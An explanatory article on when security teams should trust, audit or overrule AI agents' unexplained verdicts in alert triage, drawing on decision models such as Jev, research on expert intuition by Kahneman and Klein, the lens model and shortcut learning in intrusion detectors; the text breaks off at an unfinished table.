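# When to trust, audit or overrule an AI agent's unexplained security judgments

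## What is an unexplained security judgment by an AI agent?

An unexplained security judgment is a verdict on whether a login, email, file or program's action is hostile, given without reasons that anyone could check. It may be a label, a score or a probability. AI agents, programs that use a trained model to choose and carry out steps on their own, now make such judgments for security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch organisations' computer systems for attacks.

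Suppose an employee's account logs in at 2:10 a.m. from a country where she has never logged in before, and the monitoring software raises an alert. An AI agent closes the alert as harmless and records a 3% probability that the login is an attack, but gives no reasons. An analyst on the morning shift comes across the closed alert. She could leave it closed, or she could phone the employee, which takes five minutes and would probably settle the matter. She could also check how many of the alerts the agent has rated at 3% turned out to be attacks, though she can't learn this from the alert itself. If about three in a hundred did, she can treat the 3% as an actual probability.

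### Alerts, triage and two kinds of mistake

*The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) divides the work of a SOC into collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding to real threats. Software does most of the detecting. Programs on laptops and servers monitor for suspicious behaviour, and a central log system, or SIEM (security information and event management), compares records from many machines against rules. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of the SOC staff surveyed said that alerts from security software on individual machines trigger a response from their team, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users.

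Alert triage is the first look at a warning of this kind. The analyst or agent either dismisses the alert, closing it as harmless, or escalates it, passing it on for investigation. Practically every SOC does triage, and many cannot keep up. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. That backlog is the usual argument for handing triage to an agent. It also means that an agent's quick dismissal should often be compared with no look at all, and only sometimes with a careful human one.

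A wrong escalation wastes an investigator's time, but the investigator then discovers that the alert was harmless. A wrong dismissal is harder to catch, because people look at dismissed alerts again only by chance or in a planned review, and meanwhile the attacker carries on. The organisation may learn of the intrusion weeks later by some other route and never connect it with the dismissed alert. Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells triage agents, describes the false negative, a real threat judged benign, as the worst-case failure of such an agent.

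A small example fixes the vocabulary for both mistakes. Suppose an agent triages 100 alerts, of which 10 are attacks.

| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Dismissed | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that really are attacks, here 10%. Recall is the share of real attacks that the agent flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The miss rate is the share of real attacks that it doesn't flag, here 20%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are attacks, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Accuracy is a poor measure compared with these. The agent got 94 of the 100 alerts right, but an agent that dismissed every alert would have got 90 right without catching any attacks.

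A team can work out precision from its normal routine, since it investigates the 12 escalated alerts anyway. To work out recall, it also needs to find the two attacks among the 88 closed alerts, which means reopening and investigating closed alerts. This extra work seems to be why fewer practitioners track recall. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, found that 37% of the security practitioners surveyed track the precision of their AI tools and 25% track recall.

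### Three forms of unexplained verdict

An anomaly detector learns what is normal for a user, a machine or a network and scores how far a new event departs from it. For the login above, normal would mean the employee's usual hours, countries and devices. A high score means that the event is unusual, not that it is hostile. An employee on holiday looks unusual, while an attacker who logs in with a stolen password from the right city at ten in the morning may not. The score is also generally not a probability, so a score of 0.8 need not mean that four in five such events are attacks. Somebody has to choose the score at which the system raises an alert.

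A decision model returns a choice or a probability instead of text. The analyst, or the software around the model, asks a specific question, such as "is this login the work of someone other than the account's owner?", and gets a probability. This is closer to what she wants to know, and she can test it. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases it rates at 80% turn out to be true. How well current models pass that test, and how useful a calibrated probability is when attacks are rare, are separate questions.

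The remaining form is the one-pass verdict of a language model, which answers "hostile" or "harmless" without first working through the evidence in writing. The model often adds a rationale, but the verdict is still unexplained if the label comes first. A language model produces text in order, each word depending on the words before it, so the label cannot have depended on reasons written after it. The rationale is text that fits the label, and a wrong label might well have received an equally fluent one. It can still give the analyst something to check, such as a claim that the employee visited the same country in March. But even if the claim is true, she cannot conclude that the visit influenced the verdict.

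People sometimes call this a model's intuition. The word is harmless if it means only the learned pattern recognition that produces the verdict.

### Decision models

The decision model is the newest of the three forms, at least as a commercial product. Diogo Almeida, chief executive of TypeSafe AI in San Francisco, announced the first one, Jev, on 15 September 2026, according to *Jev CEO* (2026), a page about him by the conference organiser AI Engineer. The company sells Jev as a "System One" model, after psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thinking, as opposed to slow, deliberate thinking.

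Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, describe the interface in detail. A request has two parts. One is the state, a text or a structured record that holds whatever the model is to judge. The other is a set of typed questions about that state, and Jev accepts three types:

- Choice offers up to 255 options and returns the selected one, with a probability for every option.
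- Score places the state on an ordered scale of 2 to 10 described levels and returns a probability for each level, together with their weighted average.
- Noul asks a yes-or-no question and returns the probability that the answer is yes.

Jev generates no text. For the night-time login, the state might include the account, the hour, the country, the device and a month of earlier logins. A team could use a Noul to ask whether an intruder was at work and get a probability of 0.03. It could use a Choice to ask what to do next and get 0.90 for dismissing the alert, 0.07 for asking the employee and 0.03 for escalating. Jev answers each question in a request independently, so the answers can conflict. For example, the team might get a low probability of attack alongside a recommendation to escalate.

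A Choice or a Score comes with a confidence value. Deußer and colleagues give the formula from Jev's documentation. If there are K options and the most likely one has probability p, confidence is (K × p − 1) / (K − 1). It runs from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when the model assigns all the probability to one option. In the example, K is 3 and p is 0.90, so confidence is (2.7 − 1) / 2 = 0.85. The formula uses only the top probability, so confidence would still be 0.85 if the remaining 0.10 were entirely on "escalate" instead of mostly on "ask the employee", although a security team would want to treat those two situations very differently.

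Developers use a model's confidence to decide whether software may act without human review. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as confidence-gated routing, in which the application acts automatically on some answers and sends others to a person. Sending a case to a person because the model is not confident enough is called deferral. The application's developer chooses the threshold that the model's confidence score must meet.

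An ordinary language model can produce the same kind of output, so the format does not set decision models apart. Deußer and colleagues put identical requests to two openly downloadable models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, and told them to reply only with an option's code. In one pass, without generating text, they read the probability that each model assigned to each code as its next piece of text, then rescaled those probabilities to sum to one. The rescaling discarded little, since Qwen typically placed 99.7% of its probability on valid codes. TypeSafe promotes its low price and a training method aimed at calibrated probabilities, which it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. Deußer and colleagues spent less than ten dollars on the 346,009 requests they sent to Jev. At that rate, a SOC could buy verdicts on 3,000 alerts a day for a daily total of about nine cents, if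 its alerts were as short as the benchmark texts.

Competitors followed within days. Li and colleagues list 27 decision models or model families released between 15 September and 20 November 2026, 15 of them before October. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna with its Decisions API on 6 October, Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1 on 9 October, and Google released Gemini Decision 1 on 11 November. To study security flaws in applications that use such models, Li and colleagues collected applications from GitHub and had identified 523 by 26 November.

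Developers use the models to route requests, screen content and gate actions. Gating bears most directly on security. Before an agent deletes a folder or sends a file outside the company, the surrounding software submits the proposed action as the state, along with the question of whether it is safe, and lets the agent proceed only if the answer clears a threshold. A wrong "harmless" here has a more immediate effect than a wrong dismissal in triage. The dismissed login alert describes something that has already happened and stays in the records for later review, whereas a mistake at the gate allows the harmful action to start, quite possibly before anyone knows there was a decision to make.

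### How widely SOCs use AI agents

Surveys from 2026 differ widely on how common AI agents are, mostly because they count different things. Crowley's survey, which the security training organisation SANS Institute published in June, drew on 444 practitioners. Of these, 79% said their SOC uses AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% said the tools are part of a defined workflow, which leaves 43% using them without one. The tools range from a chatbot in a browser tab to an autonomous investigator, so these figures set only an upper limit on the use of agents.

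The best available figure for agents in particular comes from the market-research firm Gartner, as reported by Dropzone AI, a vendor. In June 2026, Gartner put the market penetration of stand-alone SOC agents at 1% to 5%, compared with 20% to 50% for assistants built into existing security products. It also warned buyers about "agent washing", the practice of calling any AI feature an agent. Bromiley's survey gives a similarly low figure. Of the 78% of practitioners who actively use AI in security, 7% described their deployment as fully autonomous, or roughly 5% of everyone asked. That survey also had vendor backing, and the SANS Institute names fourteen companies as its sponsors, including Google and Microsoft.

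*Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a much higher figure from Dropzone AI's own survey, in which 39% of respondents said they use AI for autonomous investigations. A looser definition of "autonomous" could explain much of the gap, and so could the choice of respondents. A few per cent is more believable for mid-2026, though use was rising fast. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the use of AI agents in SOCs grew 118% in a year, according to a SOC-CMM survey. The SANS and Gartner figures predate Jev, so they cannot show how many SOCs have since added a decision model to their triage.

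### Act, audit or override

The analyst with the closed login alert can respond in three ways. She can act on the verdict, which means letting it take effect without a second look, so the alert stays closed or a blocked account stays blocked. Practitioners are divided about this. In Bromiley's survey, 37% of respondents expressed confidence in AI triage without human involvement, and 30% in AI confirmation that a threat is real. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year.

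Auditing an agent means checking its verdicts against independently established truth. The analyst's team might draw 200 closed alerts at random, investigate each one fully and count how many were attacks. An audit doesn't require reasons from the agent, so it is especially useful when the agent gives none. But the result describes the agent's record over many cases, so it cannot show whether this particular login was an attack.

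An analyst overrides the verdict when she replaces it with her own in a particular case. She reopens the alert and escalates it, perhaps because she knows that the employee is on parental leave and should not be logging in. That is a good reason, since the agent may well have lacked this fact. If she reopens the alert only because it feels wrong, she is setting her own unexplained judgment against the agent's. Which judgment deserves more weight then depends on how each was formed. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein have worked out that people can form reliable intuitions when they have a regular environment, good feedback and enough practice.

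## When can a human expert's intuition be trusted?

Those conditions come from Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The two psychologists came from rival schools, one known for exposing experts' mistakes and the other for admiring their skill. They expected to disagree, but over several years of working together they found that they mostly agreed. Both concluded that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right.

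### Two schools of research

Klein's school, naturalistic decision making, studies experienced people in the settings where they work. It grew out of research on chess. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered them. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces on sight, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. In one of Chase and Simon's experiments, described by Larrick and Feiler (2015) in *Expertise in Decision Making*, masters who looked briefly at a position from a real game recalled it more accurately than novices did, but they had no such advantage when the pieces stood at random, so their better memory was specific to chess.

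In 1986 Klein and two colleagues asked how the commanders of firefighting companies make good decisions with no time to compare options. Commanders usually thought of only one option, rather than the two the researchers had guessed they would compare. They imagined carrying it out and went ahead if they saw no problem. If they did see a problem, they changed the plan, and they moved on to the next most plausible option only if they couldn't fix the first. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making.

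Researchers in Kahneman's tradition, known as heuristics and biases, expect experts to do badly and look for chances to test their judgments. The tradition goes back to a 1954 monograph by Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies of forecasts about people, such as how students would do at college or whether patients would become violent. Simple statistical formulas beat the human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, in almost every study. Kahneman read the book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how the man would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but the feeling stayed just as strong. He named this the illusion of validity.

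The two schools disagreed partly because they judged expertise by different standards. Klein's colleagues compare a professional with the best people in the same trade, whom they often identify by asking co-workers. Kahneman's colleagues compare her with the best prediction anyone could make from the same information. A clinician can outperform every novice and still predict less accurately than a formula, in which case both schools are right about her. Larrick and Feiler prefer a definition that requires repeatable superior performance, because a person can have a good reputation and reason well without it. Their example is an astrologer who reasons consistently and eloquently but cannot make accurate predictions.

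### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein both accept Simon's 1992 definition of intuition. A cue in the situation brings up information stored in the expert's memory, and that information provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. A small child recognises a dog without being able to list the features that make it one. A nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill is also recognising patterns, though these took her longer to learn.

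If this is right, an intuition can be skilled only in an environment where the available cues have a stable relationship to the outcome. Kahneman and Klein call this validity. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, even if nobody has written the sign down. But if public information could predict the future price of a share, traders would already have acted on that information and moved the price. Long-term political forecasting seems about as hopeless as predicting share prices. Philip Tetlock followed the forecasts of highly educated specialists for some fifteen years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

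A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses plenty of hands, but she can learn which bets are favourable because the cards follow fixed odds. Nobody should expect a security analyst to be right every time either, but her intuition can be trusted only if the cues she relies on make one answer more likely than another and continue to do so.

The expert must also be able to learn the cues, which Kahneman and Klein say takes prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Weather forecasters get this kind of practice, because for years they forecast the chance of rain for tomorrow and find out within a day whether it rained. Larrick and Feiler cite a 1977 study in which it rained 90% of the time when forecasters had put the chance at 90%. People in general who say they are 90% confident are typically right only about 70% of the time. A clinical psychologist, by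 contrast with a forecaster, may never learn for certain whether a patient had the condition she diagnosed.

An expert can also learn from other people's experience. Medical students start from what thousands of past studies have established, and pilots practise emergencies in simulators. Larrick and Feiler argue that such collective learning can make up for a setting where one person would learn very little by trial and error. The expert still needs practice with feedback, because reading about a cue doesn't train anyone to notice it.

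### How much does practice explain?

The main dispute since 2009 is about practice. Anders Ericsson, the psychologist most closely associated with the subject, held that top performance comes from deliberate practice, which means working with full attention on a specific task beyond one's current ability. Ordinary repetition isn't enough because people stop improving once the work stops challenging them, so a doctor who sees only elementary cases for 10,000 hours gets good at those but not at harder ones.

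The 10,000-hour figure is questionable because researchers arrived at it by finding people who were already experts and counting the hours they had put in. Talented beginners are more likely to keep going, so Larrick and Feiler suggest reading the figure as the time a gifted person needs. They add that some chess players became grandmasters in only 3,000 hours.

Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled 88 studies in a 2014 meta-analysis, *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*. They found that differences in practice accounted for about a quarter of the variation in people's performance in games, about a fifth in music and in sports, and around 1% in the professions. Ericsson objected that many of these studies had counted hours that were not deliberate practice, because no teacher had designed the exercises or corrected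 the results.

His objection has some force, particularly for the professions, where both practice and performance are hard to measure. But the low figure is also roughly what we would expect from Kahneman and Klein's account. People learn little from hours at work if the environment is irregular or the feedback is poor, and Macnamara and her colleagues found that practice mattered more in predictable activities. Either way, an analyst's fifteen years in security are weak evidence that her hunches are good.

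### The nurses who could not say how they knew

An expert may have reasons for a judgment without being able to state them. Kahneman and Klein's best example is a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not describe how.

The researchers recovered the cues through cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods for finding out what a skilled person responds to. The interviewer asks about a particular incident, including what the nurse saw and when her view of it changed, and works out the cues from the answers. She doesn't ask for a general explanation because people are unreliable about why they decided as they did. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the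 opposite of the signs of infection in adults. In a follow-up, researchers confirmed the findings with nurses from another hospital and turned them into a training programme. The method is still in use. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) applies it to recognising sepsis, for a course for nursing students.

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) shows the procedure in more detail. The study concerned necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that killed 20% to 40% of the premature infants who got it. Its early signs are ambiguous because most infants in intensive care show each of them at some point. Militello interviewed 19 nurses for up to two hours each. Every nurse recalled a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease, and the interviewer drew up a timeline and asked what she had noticed at each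 point. The interviewer then asked about a hunch that had turned out wrong and a case the nurse had missed.

The interviews contained 117 changes in a nurse's assessment, and Militello sorted the cues by how worried the nurse had been. One or two early signs from the gut, such as a swelling belly, made her watch for more. Two or more of them together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, usually made her call a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, made her call the doctor at once. The textbooks of the time mostly listed the signs without separating early from late. The experienced nurses' skill lay in judging signs in combination and checking each odd reading against what was normal for that infant.

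Interviews like these reveal the cues experts use, but not how often the experts are right. Militello's experts were nurses whom their managers had nominated, and nobody measured their accuracy. She also found few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five with one to three years in intensive care. Two years may be enough to learn the patterns, as she suggests, but five nurses are too few to settle it.

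### Wicked environments

Feedback can be quick and clear but completely misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the term "wicked environment" in 2001 for settings in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing, so that experience teaches the wrong intuitions. His example, from the medical writer Lewis Thomas, is a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was famous for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else could. The physician believed he could detect the disease from the look of the tongue, so he went round the ward feeling patients' tongues and then announced who would fall ill. He was always right, because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them typhoid.

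This man had an excellent record by the usual standards. Every prediction came true, and each success made him more confident in his method. He could have learned what was wrong only by looking at patients whose tongues he had left alone, and he had no reason to do so.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, generalized the idea. They compare the cases a person learns from with the cases she later applies the lesson to. The environment is kind if the two sets match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. Their running example is a manager who uses a test to choose among job candidates.

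| How the manager's past cases compare with the new ones | What happens in the hiring example | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly | Kind |
| They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| Some kinds of case are missing from the past | She never sees how low scorers would have performed, because she rejected them | Wicked |
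| Some past kinds of case no longer occur | Strong candidates have stopped applying, and she doesn't know it | Wicked |
| They overlap only in part | The candidates she picks get excellent mentors, which improves their results | Wicked |
| They have nothing in common | She judges by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance | Wicked |

The typhoid doctor belongs in the fifth row, with the other self-fulfilling prophecies. The fourth row goes beyond the 2001 definition, since the manager may have had accurate feedback on every past hire and still misjudge new applicants because the applicants have changed. More experience corrects random error, but it may not correct a systematic mismatch. A security analyst who never reopens the alerts she closes is in the third row, and handling another thousand alerts the same way won't change that.

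### Skill in one task and none in the next

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that psychologists had disagreed about experts because they had studied different ones. Researchers on decision making had looked mainly at people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while researchers on cognition had looked at people in static fields such as physics. Kahneman and Klein reproduce the lists he drew up from the evidence:

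- Professions with real expertise: livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts.
- Professions in which experienced people performed poorly: stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.
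- Professions on both lists: nurses, physicians and auditors.

Most of the people on the poor list have to judge what other people are like or what they will do. This is a concern for security work, which often involves guessing someone's intentions, and intelligence analysts are on the list too. Auditors are an even closer comparison. According to Kahneman and Klein, auditors may be expert with "hard" data such as accounts receivable and much weaker with "soft" data such as indications of fraud. Their source is a personal communication from Shanteau, which is a thin basis for a general rule. The claim is still plausible, because fraud, unlike an unpaid invoice, involves someone arranging the books to look normal.

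Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for having real skill in some tasks of a job and none in others that look similar. They believe this is the norm among professionals. Larrick and Feiler give an example from finance. An analyst can put a reasonable value on a company because earnings and growth are informative cues. Predicting how the share price will move from there is close to impossible, even though it uses the same knowledge and spreadsheets and clients ask the same analyst to do it.

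*The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) examined temperature and precipitation forecasts and found that accuracy differed much more between tasks than between forecasters. The predictability of the task was an excellent indicator of forecast accuracy. Forecasters do worse with hail. So "is she an expert?" is usually too broad a question. An analyst who is very good at recognising malicious software may have no particular skill at telling a disloyal employee from an unhappy one, and she and her manager may both be unaware of this limit.

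### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein conclude that skilled and unskilled intuitions feel the same. Both come from memory, quickly and without effort, and usually as a single answer. People who lack the skill to answer a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, when told that a student called Julie read fluently at the age of four and asked to guess her university grade, most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as her early reading. They have judged how precocious she was and used that to predict her grade, though it has little bearing on it.

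Checking an intuition takes effort, and clever people skip it too. In one puzzle, people have to work out the price of a ball. Bought with a bat it comes to $1.10, and the bat is a dollar dearer. The intuitive answer is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents. About half the students at universities such as MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones.

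People's confidence in a judgment seems to depend largely on how consistent the evidence is, regardless of its quality. For example, three reports that repeat one unreliable source form a consistent story, so a person who hears all three will feel more confident than she should. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise anyone assessing a judgment, including their own, to look at the environment in which it was made and the judge's history of learning that environment.

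Weather forecasters are well calibrated, and experienced bridge players are nearly as good, but both groups have had years of regular tasks and prompt feedback on their estimates. People apparently learn how confident to be under much the same conditions in which they learn the judgment itself. Without those conditions, a person can lack the skill and have no sign that she lacks it.

In an interview with the consulting firm McKinsey, the psychologists Klein and Kahneman still differed over what to do with a hunch. Klein called a gut feeling an important data point that one must then evaluate deliberately. Kahneman preferred that people postpone intuition until they have gathered the information, but accepted that under time pressure they have to follow it. They also disagreed about checklists. Klein liked them for repetitive tasks in regular environments but doubted that they help in ambiguous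 ones, where it takes expertise to tell whether a condition on the list applies. Kahneman thought people need checklists most in irregular environments, to guard against overconfidence.

### What is known of security intuition

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) relied on human intuition in a large airport security programme. It trained officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception, and to refer suspicious ones for extra screening and sometimes to the police. By 2012 it had about 3,000 of these officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007. *Aviation Security* (2013), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no good evidence that the method worked.

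GAO drew on four meta-analyses, covering more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years, which found that people who tried to detect deception from behaviour did as well as chance or slightly better. The figure was 54%, according to a passage of the report quoted in Techdirt's *TSA's $1 Billion 'Behavioral Detection' Program*. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that some of the behavioural signs were subjective. Referral rates also varied widely between airports, so officers may not have been reading the signs in the same way.

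The government had one favourable study, from April 2011. It found that the officers picked out more high-risk passengers, such as people with fraudulent documents, than random selection did. GAO criticised the study's methods. Data collection began at 24 airports, and another 18 joined more than seven months later, so seasonal changes in passengers could have distorted the comparison. Worse, the officers knew which passengers they had selected at random and which for their behaviour, and could have searched the second group harder. A forged document is also a questionable proxy for a threat to an aircraft. The Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, disputed GAO's analysis of the behavioural signs and rejected its advice to limit funding.

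The TSA then revised its list of signs. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs on the new list. According to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog*, the TSA had cited 178 documents in support, and GAO accepted three. In another review, GAO noted that the TSA had data on how well its explosives-detection dogs worked but none on how well its behaviour detection did.

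The lack of evidence does not prove that the officers had no skill, but the programme fits Kahneman and Klein's description of a setting where skill is unlikely to develop. The cues are weak because frightened and flustered passengers are common at airports and attackers are extremely rare. Officers would soon find out if they had stopped a harmless traveller, but would probably never hear if they had let a dangerous one through.

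Experts may do better with email. Rick Wash (2020), in *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, interviewed 21 IT experts about fraudulent messages they had caught in their own inboxes. They had first read each message as ordinary mail, tried to fit it into what was going on in their lives, and noticed small things that seemed off. Eventually a detail, usually a link prompting them to act, made them think of phishing. They looked for technical proof, such as where the link really led, only after they became suspicious, and then deleted or reported the message.

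Wash asked people only about fraudulent emails they had caught, so his study can't show how many they missed. Still, their position was much closer to the neonatal nurses' than to the airport officers'. They knew what their normal mail looked like, as a nurse knows what is normal for a particular infant, and they could check a suspicion within minutes. The officers were watching strangers, and if a search turned up nothing, they still could not tell whether the passenger had been lying.

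## Do the same conditions apply to a trained model?

The same conditions mostly apply to a trained model. It needs a regular environment as much as a person does, although it can use weaker regularities. It also needs practice and feedback, which it gets from training examples and their labels. Psychologists have an equation for human judgment that separates what depends on the environment from what depends on the judge, and it is useful for models too.

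### The lens model

The equation belongs to the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed in 1952 and others put into mathematical form in 1964. Suppose an analyst rates 200 logins for how suspicious they look, using three cues: the hour, the distance from the employee's home and whether the device is new. Investigators later establish which logins were attacks. A researcher then fits two formulas, each a weighted sum of the three cues. One predicts the truth as well as possible, and the other predicts the analyst's ratings as well as possible. Her accuracy is the correlation between her ratings and the truth, which is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, break it down like this:

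accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- Re is environmental regularity, the correlation between the truth and the formula that best predicts it. It measures how much the cues could reveal to someone who weighted them ideally.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if the analyst gives each cue roughly the weight it deserves.
- Rs is her consistency, the correlation between her ratings and the formula that describes her. It falls if she rates the same login differently on Monday and on Friday.
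- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if she picks up on something real that both formulas miss, such as a cue nobody listed.

When C is 0, accuracy is the product of the first three terms. If Re is 0.6, a judge who weights the cues fairly well (G = 0.8) and has a consistency of 0.7 will have an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.34. A perfectly consistent judge with the same weights reaches 0.48, which is more than 40% higher, without learning anything new about logins. Neither judge could exceed 0.6, even with perfect weights, because the cues don't predict the outcome any better than that.

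A judge can beat that limit only through C. This matters for neural networks because they are good at using combinations of cues. For example, a new country may be harmless on the employee's usual laptop, and a new laptop may be harmless in the office, but a new laptop in a new country is alarming. A weighted sum can't fully express that. For a network, it makes more sense to read Re as the accuracy of the best possible use of the available information, which no judge can beat except by luck.

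Karelaia and Hogarth collected 78 papers covering 259 task settings and nearly 320,000 judgments. People's average accuracy was 0.55, with Re at 0.79, G at 0.81 and Rs at 0.80. They calculated that average accuracy would have risen to 0.64 if each judge had applied her own weights with perfect consistency. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 example in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Formulas that imitated the clinicians were almost always more accurate than the clinicians.

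The averages are rough. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 settings. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews of this kind did not properly correct for problems such as measurement error. Most of the experiments also used only two or three cues. In settings with more than three, G was 0.71 instead of 0.88, which is discouraging for alert triage, where there may be dozens of fields. After allowing for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts weighted the cues no better than novices, although they were more consistent.

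### Algorithms against clinicians

Formulas often beat experts, as the value of consistency would suggest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared the two across 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were on average about 10% more accurate. By Kahneman and Klein's count, they did better than the clinicians in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8.

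Kahneman and Klein don't conclude that clinicians are inept, because none of these studies clearly showed clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used. People generally find strong cues if they have enough experience and good feedback. Formulas have the advantage when cues are weak, because statistical analysis is better at finding such cues and a formula uses them the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein's example is personal lending, where few borrowers default and formulas have largely replaced loan officers' judgment. Formulas also do better in highly predictable settings, such as automatic airport trains, because people's attention occasionally lapses.

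Attacks, like defaults, are rare, so a security model may deserve some trust where an analyst's hunch does not. Suppose Re is only 0.3. A person with a G of 0.7 and an Rs of 0.6 has an accuracy of 0.13, while a model with a G of 0.9 and perfect consistency reaches 0.27, which is about twice as high but still poor. A team could use the model to decide which of its 3,000 daily alerts to open first, but the model's judgment would be a bad reason to close any of them unread.

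### Shortcuts

A model's ability to find weak cues can also cause errors. Some cues predict the right answer in the training data only because of how the data was collected. A model that relies on such a cue has learned a shortcut. In the equation, its G is close to 1 on the training data but much lower in real use.

Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, found a clear example in a public dataset of network traffic from internet-connected devices. The dataset's creators had recorded each type of attack in its own period. Roy and Minu first trained a decision-tree-based model only on measurements of the traffic's behavior, such as packet sizes and timings. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.6%, and it rose to 99.3% when they added timestamps. The effect was largest for ARP spoofing, in which an attacker secretly relays the traffic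 between two devices. The model caught 36% of the spoofing traffic without timestamps and 99.5% with them.

The model had learned when the laboratory was running its attacks. A human analyst would be unlikely to make this mistake, because she knows that the date of an experiment has nothing to do with what makes something an attack. The model lacked that background knowledge, and the date was an excellent cue in its data.

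Other shortcuts are harder to spot. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, studied two neural networks that detect malicious programs. The networks relied on the empty spaces a compiler leaves in a file when it turns source code into a runnable program, which made the program's code less important to the verdict. The dataset was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

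In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five language models to recognise code with security flaws. The models were good at telling flawed code from unrelated harmless code, but when the harmless code was a repaired version of the flawed code, they wrongly flagged much of it. They could apparently recognise the kind of code that tends to have flaws, but not the flaw itself. Training the models to write out their reasoning reduced the problem, but they also missed more real flaws.

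### Five conditions for using an algorithm

Members of Klein's school tend to distrust algorithms, and Kahneman and Klein agree that the conditions for building and using one are strict. They list five:

1. The list of variables must be adequate. An agent without access to leave records may misjudge a login to the account of someone on leave.
2. There must be a reliable, measurable outcome to predict. A security team often can't establish for certain whether an alert was an attack.
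3. There must be a body of similar cases to learn from.
4. The benefits must justify the cost. Decision models make the verdicts themselves very cheap, but a team still has to pay for labelled examples and for supervision.
5. Changing conditions must be unlikely to make the algorithm obsolete. This is a hard condition to meet in security, because attackers change their methods on purpose.

Unlike human intuition, a trained model does not need rapid feedback. People learn best from a mistake while they still remember the case, but a developer can label a stored alert months later and train the model on it. The delay does harm only if attacks have changed in the meantime.

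Kahneman and Klein add that people must keep monitoring an algorithm's performance and any relevant changes in the environment. They admit that this is difficult because of automation bias, people's tendency to become less vigilant and accept a machine's judgments.

### Millions of examples, few attacks

The third condition replaces practice. The number of examples is a poor guide to whether a model has had enough practice, even though a model can process more cases in an afternoon than an analyst sees in her career. Roy and Minu's dataset holds 741,907 records of attack traffic, yet the model that used only traffic behaviour caught very different shares of the seven types.

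| Attack type | Attack records in the dataset | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
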